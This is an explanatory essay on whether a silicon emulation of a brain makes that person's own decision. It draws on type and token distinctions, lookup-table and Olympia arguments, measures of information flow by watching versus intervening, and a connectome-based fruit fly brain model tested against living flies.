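# Whether a silicon model of a brain makes the brain's own decision

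## What is being asked about the model and the brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a software model of it that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what the project would require in scanning, image processing and computing power, and largely put aside the philosophical questions. One of those questions is whether a computer that models someone's brain and reaches the same choice she does has made her decision, or has done something else with the same result. The question matters because people hold one another to their decisions and sign contracts based on them.

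Nobody can yet build such a model of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no laboratory had recorded the individual signals of nearly all the nerve cells in any animal's brain at once. The largest piece of human brain whose wiring had been imaged at full resolution measured about one cubic millimetre. The example here is therefore invented. Ana has a job offer in another city and must accept or refuse it by Friday. On Monday, a silicon model of her brain, in a laboratory across town, starts from the state her brain is in. It receives everything she learns that week: the salary, the rents, her sister's opinion. On Thursday evening, Ana and the model both settle on accepting.

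### Same choice, same process, her choice

Someone who asks whether the model made "the same decision" may have any of three questions in mind.

The model made the same choice as Ana on Thursday, but a coin flip would have matched her half the time, so a single agreement is weak evidence. The question is whether the two would agree across many offers, including ones Ana will never receive.

One question is whether the model runs the same process as the brain. Ana may have accepted the job because the pay outweighed the distance from her family. A program could print "accept" without weighing either, because she has said yes to most things in the past.

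Is the model's choice Ana's own, made on her behalf and binding on her? If the model had emailed its acceptance of the job offer on Wednesday, while Ana was still thinking, would she have had a new employer?

These questions can have different answers in ordinary life. An old friend may foresee Ana's choices very well without thinking the way she does. A lawyer who holds her power of attorney can bind her while reasoning nothing like her, even to something she would have turned down. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for emulation make a related distinction between a model whose activity resembles one individual's brain more than any other brain, one that can fill a person's social role, one with the same kind of conscious experience, and one that counts as a continuation of the person. They remark that it is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another. The criteria do not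 include authority, and meeting all of them would not settle whether a model may sign for Ana while she is alive and across town.

### What a decision is, and when two are the same

Neuroscientists' working definition of a decision, as given in the textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021), is "a commitment to a proposition, action, or plan" that rests on evidence, memory and expected outcomes. The commitment is provisional, since no movement need follow and the decider may change their mind. Shadlen and Kiani (2013), in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, stress that the timing of the process is not tied to the immediate demands of sensing and acting, which separates Ana's four days of thought from a reflex. Platt, Dayan and colleagues, in *Neuronal Correlates of Decision Making*, treat a decision as having a beginning and ending in commitment. Together, these accounts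 describe a decision as the process in which a system weighs options and settles on one, including the commitment that ends it.

Some philosophers use "decision" more narrowly, for the momentary act of forming an intention, and count deliberation as something that comes before it. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* uses "decision-making" for the deliberation and selection, and "intention commitment" for the settled result. If "decision" has the narrow meaning, asking whether Ana's model ran the same process is asking about what comes before a decision. The question can be asked with either meaning, but an argument can go wrong by switching between them, for instance by showing that two commitments have the same content and concluding that the whole decision was the same.

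"The same", like "decision", needs careful definition. Philosophers distinguish a type, which can occur many times, from a token, which is one dated occurrence in one place. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to his daughter, "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words counted by type and four counted by token, and both counts are correct.

The same is true of proofs. Two students in different towns prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. Each assumes that it is a fraction in lowest terms and derives a contradiction by showing that the top and bottom would both have to be even. They have given the same proof, but their acts of proving it are separate events. A mistake by the first student doesn't change what the second wrote, and neither earns marks for the other's work. A third student, who reaches the result by counting how often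 2 appears among the prime factors, has proved the same theorem by a different proof.

There were likewise two tokens on Thursday evening, one in Ana's head and one in a machine across town. "Ana and the model made the same decision" may be true of the decision type, but it is false of the tokens, and a better copy would not change that. Which sense matters depends on why one is asking. Moral assessment seems to depend largely on the type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Types and Tokens* reports that most ethicists from Mill to Ross take a particular act to be right only if it would be right for anyone in similar circumstances, though some assess only particular acts. Whether someone has signed an offer depends on the token, so Ana's signing does not mean that a neighbour who reasoned identically about an identical offer has signed too.

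It is also hard to decide how specific the type should be. "Accepting a job" is a type with millions of tokens, "accepting this job because the pay outweighs the distance" has far fewer, and a type that specified the exact firing of every cell might have only one. If the type is broad enough, almost any program makes Ana's decision, but if it is too narrow, Ana herself would not make the same decision twice, because, as *Decision-Making and Consciousness* points out, people who face identical facts on two occasions do not always choose alike. Much of the disagreement about silicon models is about which level of detail between these extremes is useful.

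### Predictor, adviser, delegate, decider

The model's role in Ana's week depends on what it contributes to the reply she sends. A predictor forecasts what someone will choose, by whatever method, without affecting the choice. An adviser gives a reason or a piece of evidence to someone else, who still decides. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who settles a factual question, judging that a defendant poses a limited risk of reoffending, before a judge decides whether to grant parole. A delegate makes the choice on another's authority, and the law calls such a person an agent. A decider is the system whose own process settles the choice and produces the action.

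Ana's model is a predictor if its answer stays in a sealed envelope until she has replied to the employer. It is an adviser if she opens the envelope on Thursday morning and counts the answer among her reasons. It is a delegate if she has told the employer to treat its reply as her own. It is the decider if its own weighing determines which reply is sent, whether or not anyone gave it permission.

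We can test for these roles by supposing that the model had output "refuse" while everything else that week stayed the same. If the envelope is sealed, the employer gets the same reply. If it is open, the reply may change, depending on how much Ana trusts the model. If the model controls the outgoing mail, the reply changes. The test does not separate a delegate from an unauthorised decider, because that difference depends on whether Ana authorised the model beforehand, which can't be found by inspecting the circuitry.

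Whether a model is a delegate or a predictor also doesn't depend on how good it is. A crude program can be a delegate if Ana appoints it, and even a perfect copy of her brain is only a predictor of her reply while its answer stays in the envelope. This doesn't settle whether a decision of Ana's type took place inside the machine while it was producing the forecast.

### Models of behaviour, of activity and of mechanism

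A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and many change with use, which is one way a brain retains what it has learned.

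Weighing can be visible in how neurons fire. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and shifts its gaze to report which way most of them drift. According to Platt and colleagues, certain neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, add up the evidence for one direction. Their firing rate climbs as evidence comes in, and once it reaches a boundary the eyes move. This account fits both the choices and their timing well, but these are quick decisions in contrived settings. Ana's choice is much more like buying a car, which takes a long time and draws on many sources of information, and Platt and colleagues themselves ask whether the model extends to choices of that kind.

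Models differ in how much of the brain's process they reproduce. A model of behaviour reproduces what a person does. A survey by Zanichelli and colleagues describes a language model that has learned from someone's diary and writes convincingly in the author's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine its author's brain. A model of neural activity reproduces signals recorded inside the brain, such as the firing of a few thousand neurons over an hour. This is closer to the brain's process, but according to the same survey, recordings alone often don't determine a model's settings. Two models can therefore reproduce the same recordings while their parts affect one another differently.

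An emulation goes further and reproduces the mechanism. It produces the brain's outputs by means of the same internal causal dynamics, at some stated level of detail (how fine a level a decision requires is unsettled). Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the brain at time *t* and *I* its input. The brain moves from state to state by a rule *f* and produces output by a rule *g*:

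*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

The model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs, its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This rules out a model that follows a different internal rule from the brain's and produces matching outputs only because of how *G* translates its states.

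Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, an emulation of Ana might still be good even if it refused the job on an evening when she accepted it, provided the decision was close.

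### Causal role and material

Whether silicon could run Ana's process at all depends on what makes something a mental state of a given kind. Functionalists say it is the state's causal role, meaning how it relates to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with pain, which is, very roughly, the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. In humans some kind of neural activity plays that role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain. By the same reasoning, if a state of Ana's model played the role that her wish to stay near her family plays in her, it would be a wish to stay near her family. Matching her behaviour would not be enough for a functionalist, because the role includes relations to other inner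 states.

The opposing view is that the material matters. Its classic statement is the identity thesis, which Place, Feigl and Smart introduced in the 1950s. According to the thesis, every kind of mental state, such as pain, is nothing other than one kind of brain state, just as lightning is nothing other than an electrical discharge. It seems to follow that nothing without a brain like ours can share our beliefs and desires, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Ana's model could then match her at every step and have no wishes to weigh. Some philosophers think the thesis rules out less than it seems to. A weaker version, on which every particular mental event is a physical event but types of mental event need not match types of physical event, leaves room for silicon.

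### Deciding and being conscious

The dispute about material is often about consciousness, or whether there would be anything it is like to be the model. The question of decision can be asked separately, because much of what neuroscientists call deciding happens without awareness. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* describes two parents who sleep through traffic and thunder but wake when their baby cries. Their brains must have told the sounds apart and decided to wake while neither parent was conscious. The chapter also suggests that awareness of a thing may arise from a decision, an unconscious commitment to the possibility of reporting it to someone, though it acknowledges that this does not yet explain what an experience feels like. If something like this is right, decision is more basic than consciousness and can be studied first.

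Separating decision from consciousness is harder to defend in Ana's case than in that of the sleeping parents. The same chapter uses "deliberation" only as a metaphor for what happens in the monkey's brain, since deliberation proper implies conscious intention, and Ana was deliberating in the full sense. One could therefore accept that an unconscious system settles on left or right but doubt that it could do what she did. Proponents of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the irreducible causal power of a physical system over itself, reject the separation and hold that only a conscious entity decides anything. On their view, we would have to find out whether Ana's model is conscious before we could say whether it decided.

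## A three-part circuit, its recording, its lookup table and its copy

A circuit with three parts is small enough to check completely. Part A carries a reason for accepting, such as the pay in Ana's job offer. Part B carries a veto, such as news that her family needs her at home. Part D holds the decision. Each part is either off (0) or on (1), and at every step D takes a new value by the rule

next D = (A and not B) or (D and not B).

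A reason switches D on if no veto is present, and D then keeps itself on until a veto arrives. Let D start at 0. At step 1, A is 1 and B is 0. From step 2 onwards, both are 0. D becomes 1 at step 1 and stays at 1.

### Four devices with the same output

Suppose three other devices stand beside the circuit. The first is a tape recording of the circuit's run, which shows 1 at every step because D was 1 during that run. The second is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible history of inputs. A and B have four possible combinations at each step, so a table for ten steps needs 4 to the power 10, or 1,048,576, rows. Twenty steps would take over a trillion rows, while the circuit would still need only one memory cell. The third is a copy of the circuit built with relays instead of transistors. It has its own parts for A, B and D, connected by the same rule.

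All four devices show 1 from step 1 onwards in that run, so an observer would have to change something to tell them apart.

In the veto test, B turns on at step 2. The circuit and the copy go to 0 and stay there, because A is off by then and D can no longer keep itself on. The table also goes to 0, since it has a row for that history of inputs. The recording keeps showing 1.

In the clamp test, B stays off, and an experimenter forces D to 0 after step 1 and then releases it. The circuit and the copy stay at 0, because the reason has gone and no "on" state remains to sustain itself. In the table, the experimenter can force only the output line. The table returns to 1 at the next step, because its output depends only on the history of inputs, which the clamp did not change. The recording also returns to 1.

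| Device | D after steps 1 to 4, undisturbed | Veto at step 2 | D clamped to 0 after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rebuilt copy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lookup table | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Recording | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The table is functionally equivalent to the circuit for ten steps, meaning that it gives the same output for every input. The copy also shares the circuit's causal organisation, which is the full set of dependences among its parts, including those that a given run does not use. The clamp reveals the difference. It is an intervention, in which someone sets one part of a system to a chosen state from outside to see what else changes.

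A lookup table can pass both tests. A, B and D have eight possible combinations, so an engineer could list the next value of D for each in a table of eight rows, with D fed back in as one of the inputs. It passes because it is the circuit's rule written out. The million-row table fails because the present state of D makes no difference to its next state.

### Information flow by watching and by intervening

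Information flow in a system is the pattern of which parts affect which others, and when. We can try to measure it by watching the system or by intervening in it, and the two methods can give quite different results.

The standard measure for watching is transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, derived to separate information that systems exchange from information that they merely share. Let *x* and *y* be the present states of a source X and a target Y, and *y*′ the target's next state. In its simplest form, which looks back one step, the transfer entropy is

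*T*(X→Y) = Σ *p*(*y*′, *y*, *x*) log₂ [ *p*(*y*′ | *y*, *x*) / *p*(*y*′ | *y*) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of the three states. The fraction compares two forecasts of the target's next state, one from the source and the target together and one from the target alone. If the source never improves the forecast, the fraction is always 1 and the transfer entropy is zero. Schreiber tried the measure on the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient and found a stronger flow from heart to breath than the other way, though he acknowledged that both might be responding to an outside trigger.

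In the undisturbed run of the circuit, B is 0 at every step, so knowing B never improves a forecast of D. The transfer entropy from B to D is therefore zero, even though the veto test shows that B can switch D off.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed a measure that rests on intervention instead, and they compare the idea to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. Write "do *x*" for setting the source to *x* from outside, and "do *s*" for holding the other parts in state *s*. The flow is then

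*I*(X→Y | do *s*) = Σ *p*(*x* | do *s*) *p*(*y*′ | do *x*, do *s*) log₂ [ *p*(*y*′ | do *x*, do *s*) / *q*(*y*′) ],

where *q*(*y*′) is the average of *p*(*y*′ | do *x*, do *s*) over the settings of the source. Suppose a fair coin sets B while an experimenter holds A at 0 and D at 1. The next D is then always the opposite of B, so the flow from B to D is 1 bit. With D held at 0, the next D is 0 whatever the coin does, and the flow is zero, since there is no decision to veto. The coin is necessary. Ay and Polani weight each setting by how often the system itself would produce it, so a veto that never occurs contributes nothing to their measure until someone supplies it.

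One of their examples shows how two models can match the same recordings and still differ inside. A source produces a random bit, and X and Y both copy it. In the first version of the system, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree and otherwise takes a random value. X and Y always agree, so the two versions produce the same observations, however long anyone watches. But if we hold Y fixed and vary X, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and about 0.31 bits in the second.

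The two measures can differ widely even in a constantly active system. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared them on a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that all update together, each from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Most of the row repeats a fixed pattern, and small moving shapes called gliders travel across it. In the repeating background, transfer entropy almost vanishes, because each cell's past already predicts its next state. The flow measured by intervention is about as large there as in the gliders, because changing a cell would change its neighbour. For influence moving one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 after allowing for the other neighbour, and flow measured by intervention averaged 0.523 bits. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend finding the causes by intervention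 where possible, then using transfer entropy to follow the computation that runs through them.

Watching can also suggest an influence that isn't there. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, describe two identical chains of dominoes, side by side, that a single event sets off at the same moment. Each fall in the left chain reliably predicts the fall of the next domino in the right chain, but it causes only the next fall in its own chain.

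Transfer entropy cannot identify which domino makes the sixth one on the right fall. If nobody knows when the push will come, the fifth domino on the left improves the forecast for the sixth on the right, so the measure is positive. The left domino adds nothing to the forecast once we know the state of the fifth domino on the right. But the fifth domino on the right also adds nothing once we know the state of the fifth on the left, even though the right one is the cause. We can find the cause by holding up one domino at a time. If we hold up the fifth domino on the left, the right chain falls as before, but if we hold up the fifth on the right, the right chain stops there. Ana's brain and her model are like these chains as long as neither receives the other's output.

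Transfer entropy can also attribute to one part information that comes from two parts jointly. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let the next Y be X xor Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The next Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given Y alone, but certain given both X and Y, so every term in the transfer entropy is log₂(1/½) and the total from X to Y is 1 bit. However, X alone gives no information about the next Y, so this bit comes from the pair. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) describes this joint part as synergistic and uses a variant by James, Zakirov and Crutchfield, called intrinsic transfer entropy, that leaves it out.

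Intervention does not remove this difficulty. The flow from X to the next Y is zero if an experimenter sets X and lets Y vary, but 1 bit if the experimenter also holds Y fixed. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses an xor example like this one against Ay and Polani's measure. The paper also points out that when one cause nearly always copies the other, the flow from the first with the second held fixed falls towards zero, although the mechanism combining them has not changed. A list of how strongly each part affects every other part is therefore a poor basis for comparing two systems. It is better to compare the rules by which each part responds to all the others at once.

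### Causal topology, and why a rock does not decide

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a similar criterion of sameness. He uses "causal topology" to mean the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how they physically produce their effects. He holds that systems with the same causal topology have the same mental properties, and he supports this with an argument about replacing neurons one at a time.

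Chalmers makes the idea exact with combinatorial-state automata. An ordinary finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of possible states, which have no internal structure, and a rule that gives the next state for each present state and input. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a list of values, one for each part, and each part has its own rule that determines its next value from the inputs and the values of the parts. A physical system implements the automaton if it has a distinct physical part for each entry in the list and those parts cause one another to change as the rules require. The rules must hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur. The relay copy of the A-B-D circuit meets this condition, but the recording does not.

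The condition is strict because of an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1988, which could make every claim about what a physical system computes trivial. If a rock's molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement, we can map its starting arrangement to "reason present, no veto, D off" and every later arrangement to "no reason, no veto, D on". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same run as the circuit. If such a mapping is enough to implement a computation, a rock implements every finite automaton, and it is trivial that Ana's model runs the same process as her brain.

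Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the natural reply that a device doesn't multiply just because someone can interpret one of its runs as 3 × 3 = 9. It has to give the right product for other numbers too. The rock fails the veto test in the same way, because none of its arrangements stands for "veto present". Campero and colleagues add that this may not settle the matter, because someone who is free to group physical states however they like can construct a mapping that covers the unused possibilities too. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts is much harder to meet by clever grouping, because the rock would need one region for B and another for D, and changing the B region would have to change the D region.

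A circuit's states can still be interpreted in more than one way. Campero and colleagues give the example of a device that puts out 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means 1, and "or" if 5 volts means 0, though its causal topology is the same in both cases. Relabelling can't stop B from affecting D, but nothing inside the circuit makes D's "on" state mean "accept" rather than "refuse". To settle that, we have to look at what D is connected to, which in Ana's case includes the hand that signs the letter.

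### Simulation, implementation, realisation and duplication

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes four relations that people tend to confuse when they say that a computer "simulates" a brain. The paper is about consciousness, but its definitions concern causal structure and can be applied to decisions.

- **External simulation**: an observer interprets the states of one system as representing the states of another, as a meteorologist interprets numbers in a computer as air pressure and wind.
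- **Implementation**: some correspondence between a system's physical states and the states of a computation preserves every transition, across the whole range of inputs and perturbations for which the computation is defined.
- **Intrinsic realisation**: the system implements the computation, and the states in the correspondence are real distinctions within the system that affect how it behaves when something disturbs it. An observer's way of grouping states is not enough.
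- **Duplication**: the system also reproduces the physical constitution of the original.

The tape of the A-B-D circuit is at most an external simulation. The relay copy is an intrinsic realisation, and only another transistor circuit would be a duplicate. A silicon model of Ana's brain can't be a duplicate, but it doesn't need to be one to make her brain's decision if decisions depend on organisation. According to Kanai and Ma, the argument that a simulated brain doesn't think, just as simulated water isn't wet, shows only that the simulation isn't a duplicate.

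In earlier work Kanai and Ma had used a definition of sameness that looked only at inputs and outputs. Two internal states *x* and *y* count as the same functional state if

*o*(δ\*(*x*, *w*)) = *o*(δ\*(*y*, *w*)) for every sequence of inputs *w*,

where δ\* gives the state that the system reaches after *w*, and *o* gives its output. Consider an ideal lookup table for the A-B-D circuit that never runs out of rows. By this definition its countless histories fall into just two groups, those that leave D on and those that leave D off. The circuit also has two states, on and off, so the definition treats the table and the circuit as the same system. Kanai and Ma still regard that as a consistent result about behaviour, but now think it misses differences in mechanism that may matter. Their new definition counts two states as the same only if they also respond alike to every internal intervention,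 whichever internal parts one then reads.

A defender of the table could object that the clamp test, though an internal intervention, was unfair because the experimenter clamped only the output line. On this view, the stored history of inputs plays the role of D in the table. If the experimenter had overwritten that history with one in which A never came on, the table would have stayed at 0, as the circuit did.

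For the A-B-D circuit this complaint has some force, because the circuit has only one part that keeps a state. An example of Kanai and Ma's has two, *x* and *y*, along with an input *u*:

next *x* = *y*,  next *y* = *x* xor *u*,  output = *x*.

A single pulse of input travels back and forth between *x* and *y* for ever. An experimenter can change *x* and leave *y* alone. In a lookup table for this machine, one stored history has to stand in for both, and no separate part of the table corresponds to *x*. An observer can sort the histories by what *x* and *y* would have been, but the sorting is the observer's work. A machine with one register for *x* and another for *y* does have the right parts. Kanai and Ma do not ban tables outright. If someone built a table with parts that responded to interventions as *x* and *y* do, it would realise the structure and would be a table only in name. (The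 same test separates the two-register machine from an "unfolded" version with new components for every time step, which critics of theories like integrated information theory use in what they call the unfolding argument.)

Kanai and Ma derive a theorem from these definitions: if a property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal structure, any system with the same structure has the same property. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem applies to a given property only if that property does depend on intrinsic causal structure alone, which is hotly disputed for consciousness. It is easier to accept for decisions, at least as defined here, because weighing options is largely a matter of reasons affecting the outcome.

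The theorem covers systems with finitely many states that move in discrete, deterministic steps, but brains are noisy and continuous, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. It says that a close match in structure guarantees a close match in the property, provided that small differences in structure can produce only small differences in the property. The final choice does not meet this condition when a decision is close, because a small difference in structure can change which side wins. How the reasons are weighed may be more stable.

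The definitions also don't specify how finely to divide a system into parts. The rule for D is logically the same as "(A or D) and not B", so an engineer could build it as first written, with two "and" gates feeding an "or" gate, or with one "or" gate feeding one "and" gate. The two circuits have the same causal organisation if the parts are A, B and D, but not if the parts are gates, because only the first circuit has a gate that computes "D and not B", which an experimenter could jam. Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and leave it open. For Ana's model, the choice is whether the parts that have to match are brain regions, cells, synapses or something smaller.

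### Block's talking lookup table

Ned Block had used a lookup table decades earlier to argue that behaviour does not settle whether a system is intelligent. Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. A machine searches the list for one that begins exactly as the current conversation has, and types its next line. Anyone talking to it for an hour would find it as sensible as a person. But the machine only looks up its replies, and the intelligence in them is the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so a system could match a person in everything it would say and still not be intelligent.

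A lookup table for an hour of conversation would need more rows than the observable universe has atoms. Even the A-B-D circuit, with two on-off inputs, needs over a million rows for ten steps. This is a good reason not to worry that Ana's model is secretly a lookup table. Critics often object to Block that no such machine could exist, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his argument only requires that the machine be conceivable.

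Someone or something would have to work out each answer in a table of Ana's answers to every possible week. If engineers filled the table by running an emulation of her brain through each of those weeks, and if that emulation decides, then a decision of Ana's type took place for each row before the table was switched on. When the table later gives "accept", it retrieves the result of an earlier decision. If the rows arose by some extremely unlikely accident, with no emulation behind them, there may have been no decision at all.

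### Maudlin's Olympia and the parts that do nothing

Causal organisation, as defined here, includes dependences that a given run never uses. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that this creates a problem, at least for anyone who holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. His example was Olympia, a machine built from water troughs. The A-B-D circuit can be used to construct a smaller version of the example.

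Suppose we add a spare copy of the circuit and a monitor to the recording of the undisturbed run. The monitor compares A, B and D with their expected values at each step. If any value differs, the monitor switches control to the spare copy, which starts from the actual values. In the undisturbed run, the recording supplies every output and the spare copy does nothing. In the veto test, the monitor detects that B is on, and the spare copy sets D to 0. In the clamp test, the monitor detects that D is 0 instead of the expected 1, and the spare copy keeps D at 0. This assembly passes every test that the circuit passes.

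Now someone cuts the wire to the spare copy and repeats the undisturbed run. That wire would have carried no signal, so the run is the same as before. Yet the assembly is now only a recording with a useless monitor. If running the computation had made it conscious, cutting an idle wire would have removed its consciousness without changing anything that went on in it, which Maudlin found very hard to believe.

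One response is that inactive parts are relevant. Campero and colleagues observe that integrated information theory counts inactive elements towards a system's causal power, and that an artificial neuron that isn't firing still carries information. B, for example, is off for the whole undisturbed run, but D stays on only because B is off, and the rule uses B's value at every step. Campero and colleagues also report the philosopher Colin Klein's point, which favours Maudlin, that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

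Kanai and Ma try to keep the unused possibilities while excluding the idle machinery. They require that the components responsible for what would have happened also contribute to what does happen. At every step, their two-register machine reads and writes the register whose change would alter the future. Olympia's spare copy does nothing during the run, so it does not count as part of the structure that the run realises. This seems right about the spare copy, but the monitor is a harder case. It checks the inputs at every step, and if the tape keeps playing only while the monitor finds no mismatch, the monitor does contribute to what happens. The requirement therefore has to apply to each component separately, and someone has to decide what counts as a component.

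The objection has less force against a claim about decisions. Maudlin relied on the idea that an experience depends only on what is happening at the time, but whether someone weighed a reason also depends on what they would have done if things had been different. If Ana would have accepted the job however far it was from her family, she didn't weigh the distance, even if she thought about it all week. So it isn't absurd that cutting an idle wire could change whether a system was open to a veto. Even with the wire intact, Olympia was a poor candidate for making the circuit's decision, because its output on the undisturbed run came from the tape, which would have shown 1 whether or not A had supplied a reason for that output.

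## The fly brain model and how much detail a decision needs

Experiments can help show which parts of a model have to match parts of a brain, and researchers have got furthest with this in the fruit fly. They have traced almost all the neurons in its brain, and the synapses between them, from electron microscope images of thin slices. The resulting connectome, or wiring diagram, shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but it comes from a dead brain and contains no activity. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model built from a connectome and compares it with living flies.

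### From a wiring diagram to a network that spikes

Shiu's team modelled each of 127,400 neurons as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest devices that behaves at all like a neuron. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back to rest when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the unit fires a spike, drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Between spikes, two equations govern a neuron's voltage *v* and the input *g* acting on it, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts:

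d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5.

When another neuron fires, *g* changes by a weight *w* after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds:

*w* = number of synapses × sign × 0.275.

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. A separate program had predicted the transmitter from the images. If it predicted GABA or glutamate at more than half of a neuron's synapses, all of that neuron's connections got a minus sign, so its spikes make the neurons it connects to less likely to fire. All other neurons got a plus sign.

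The team tuned only the last number, 0.275, and took the other settings from earlier measurements and models. The equations imply that a single spike needs about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together. The model needs no training. Every neuron's resting firing rate is zero, so nothing happens in the model until someone stimulates it.

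### Sugar, bitter and the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed tube it eats with. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* describes a sequence in which a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the first segment, and other motor neurons then extend the second segment and spread the tip. The neurons that taste sugar don't connect directly to MN9, so their signal has to reach it through other neurons.

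In the simulation, an experimenter makes the sugar-tasting neurons fire at random moments at a chosen average rate. Their spikes bring some of the neurons they connect to to threshold, those neurons excite or inhibit others, and MN9 starts to fire. When the sugar neurons fire at 10 spikes per second, 45 neurons respond, and at 200 spikes per second, 455 do. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it responded in every simulation with the correct weights.

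Bitter taste works much like the veto in the A-B-D circuit. If the bitter-tasting neurons fire strongly at the same time as the sugar neurons, MN9 stops firing. Another group of taste neurons, Ir94e, has a weaker effect. The model predicted that they would block the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, which nobody had known. Shiu's team confirmed this by stimulating the same neurons in living flies. The circuit's response therefore depends on the strength of the sugar as well as on whether there is a veto.

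The fly's response to what is on its mouthparts is a decision only in a limited sense. The fly responds at once, so the response would probably fail Shadlen and Kiani's condition that a decision's timing be free of immediate demands. But the circuit does weigh one input against another and commit the fly to a movement, and researchers can inspect every step.

### Predictions tested in living flies

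Shiu and colleagues tested the model with optogenetics, in which researchers breed flies so that light can switch chosen neurons on or off. In the largest test, they switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model, with each type driven at 50 spikes per second, had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no lift every time would have been right about 92. The 10 out of 11 is much better evidence, because only 14 of the 106 types made the fly lift its proboscis.

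The model had also identified six neurons as necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them made flies respond less often. It had identified five other neurons as unnecessary, and was correct about four. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The difference would have been hard to guess from the synapse counts.

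Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 types. The tests were interventions, the kind of test that separated the A-B-D circuit from its lookup table. But most of them checked only whether a neuron or a movement responds, and Shiu's team do not expect the model's exact firing rates to be right.

The same predictions suggest that the fly's choice depends heavily on which neurons connect and whether they excite or inhibit each other, and much less on the exact strength of the connections. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger lowered the accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory did much more damage. Bitter no longer blocked the response to sugar, and in the test of 106 types the rate of false alarms rose from 1% to 16%.

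### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's errors occur because its neurons don't fire at rest. A neuron called Phantom inhibits another called Scapula, which inhibits a third that helps drive MN9. Activating Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because it stops Scapula from inhibiting the third neuron. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

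The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea. Living flies need Usnea to respond to sugar, but in the model it was neither necessary nor sufficient for that response. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that neurons use to make neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that can act far beyond a single synapse, the effect was the same as silencing Usnea. The model leaves out neuropeptides, as well as the shapes of neurons and the gap junctions through which current passes directly from one cell to another.

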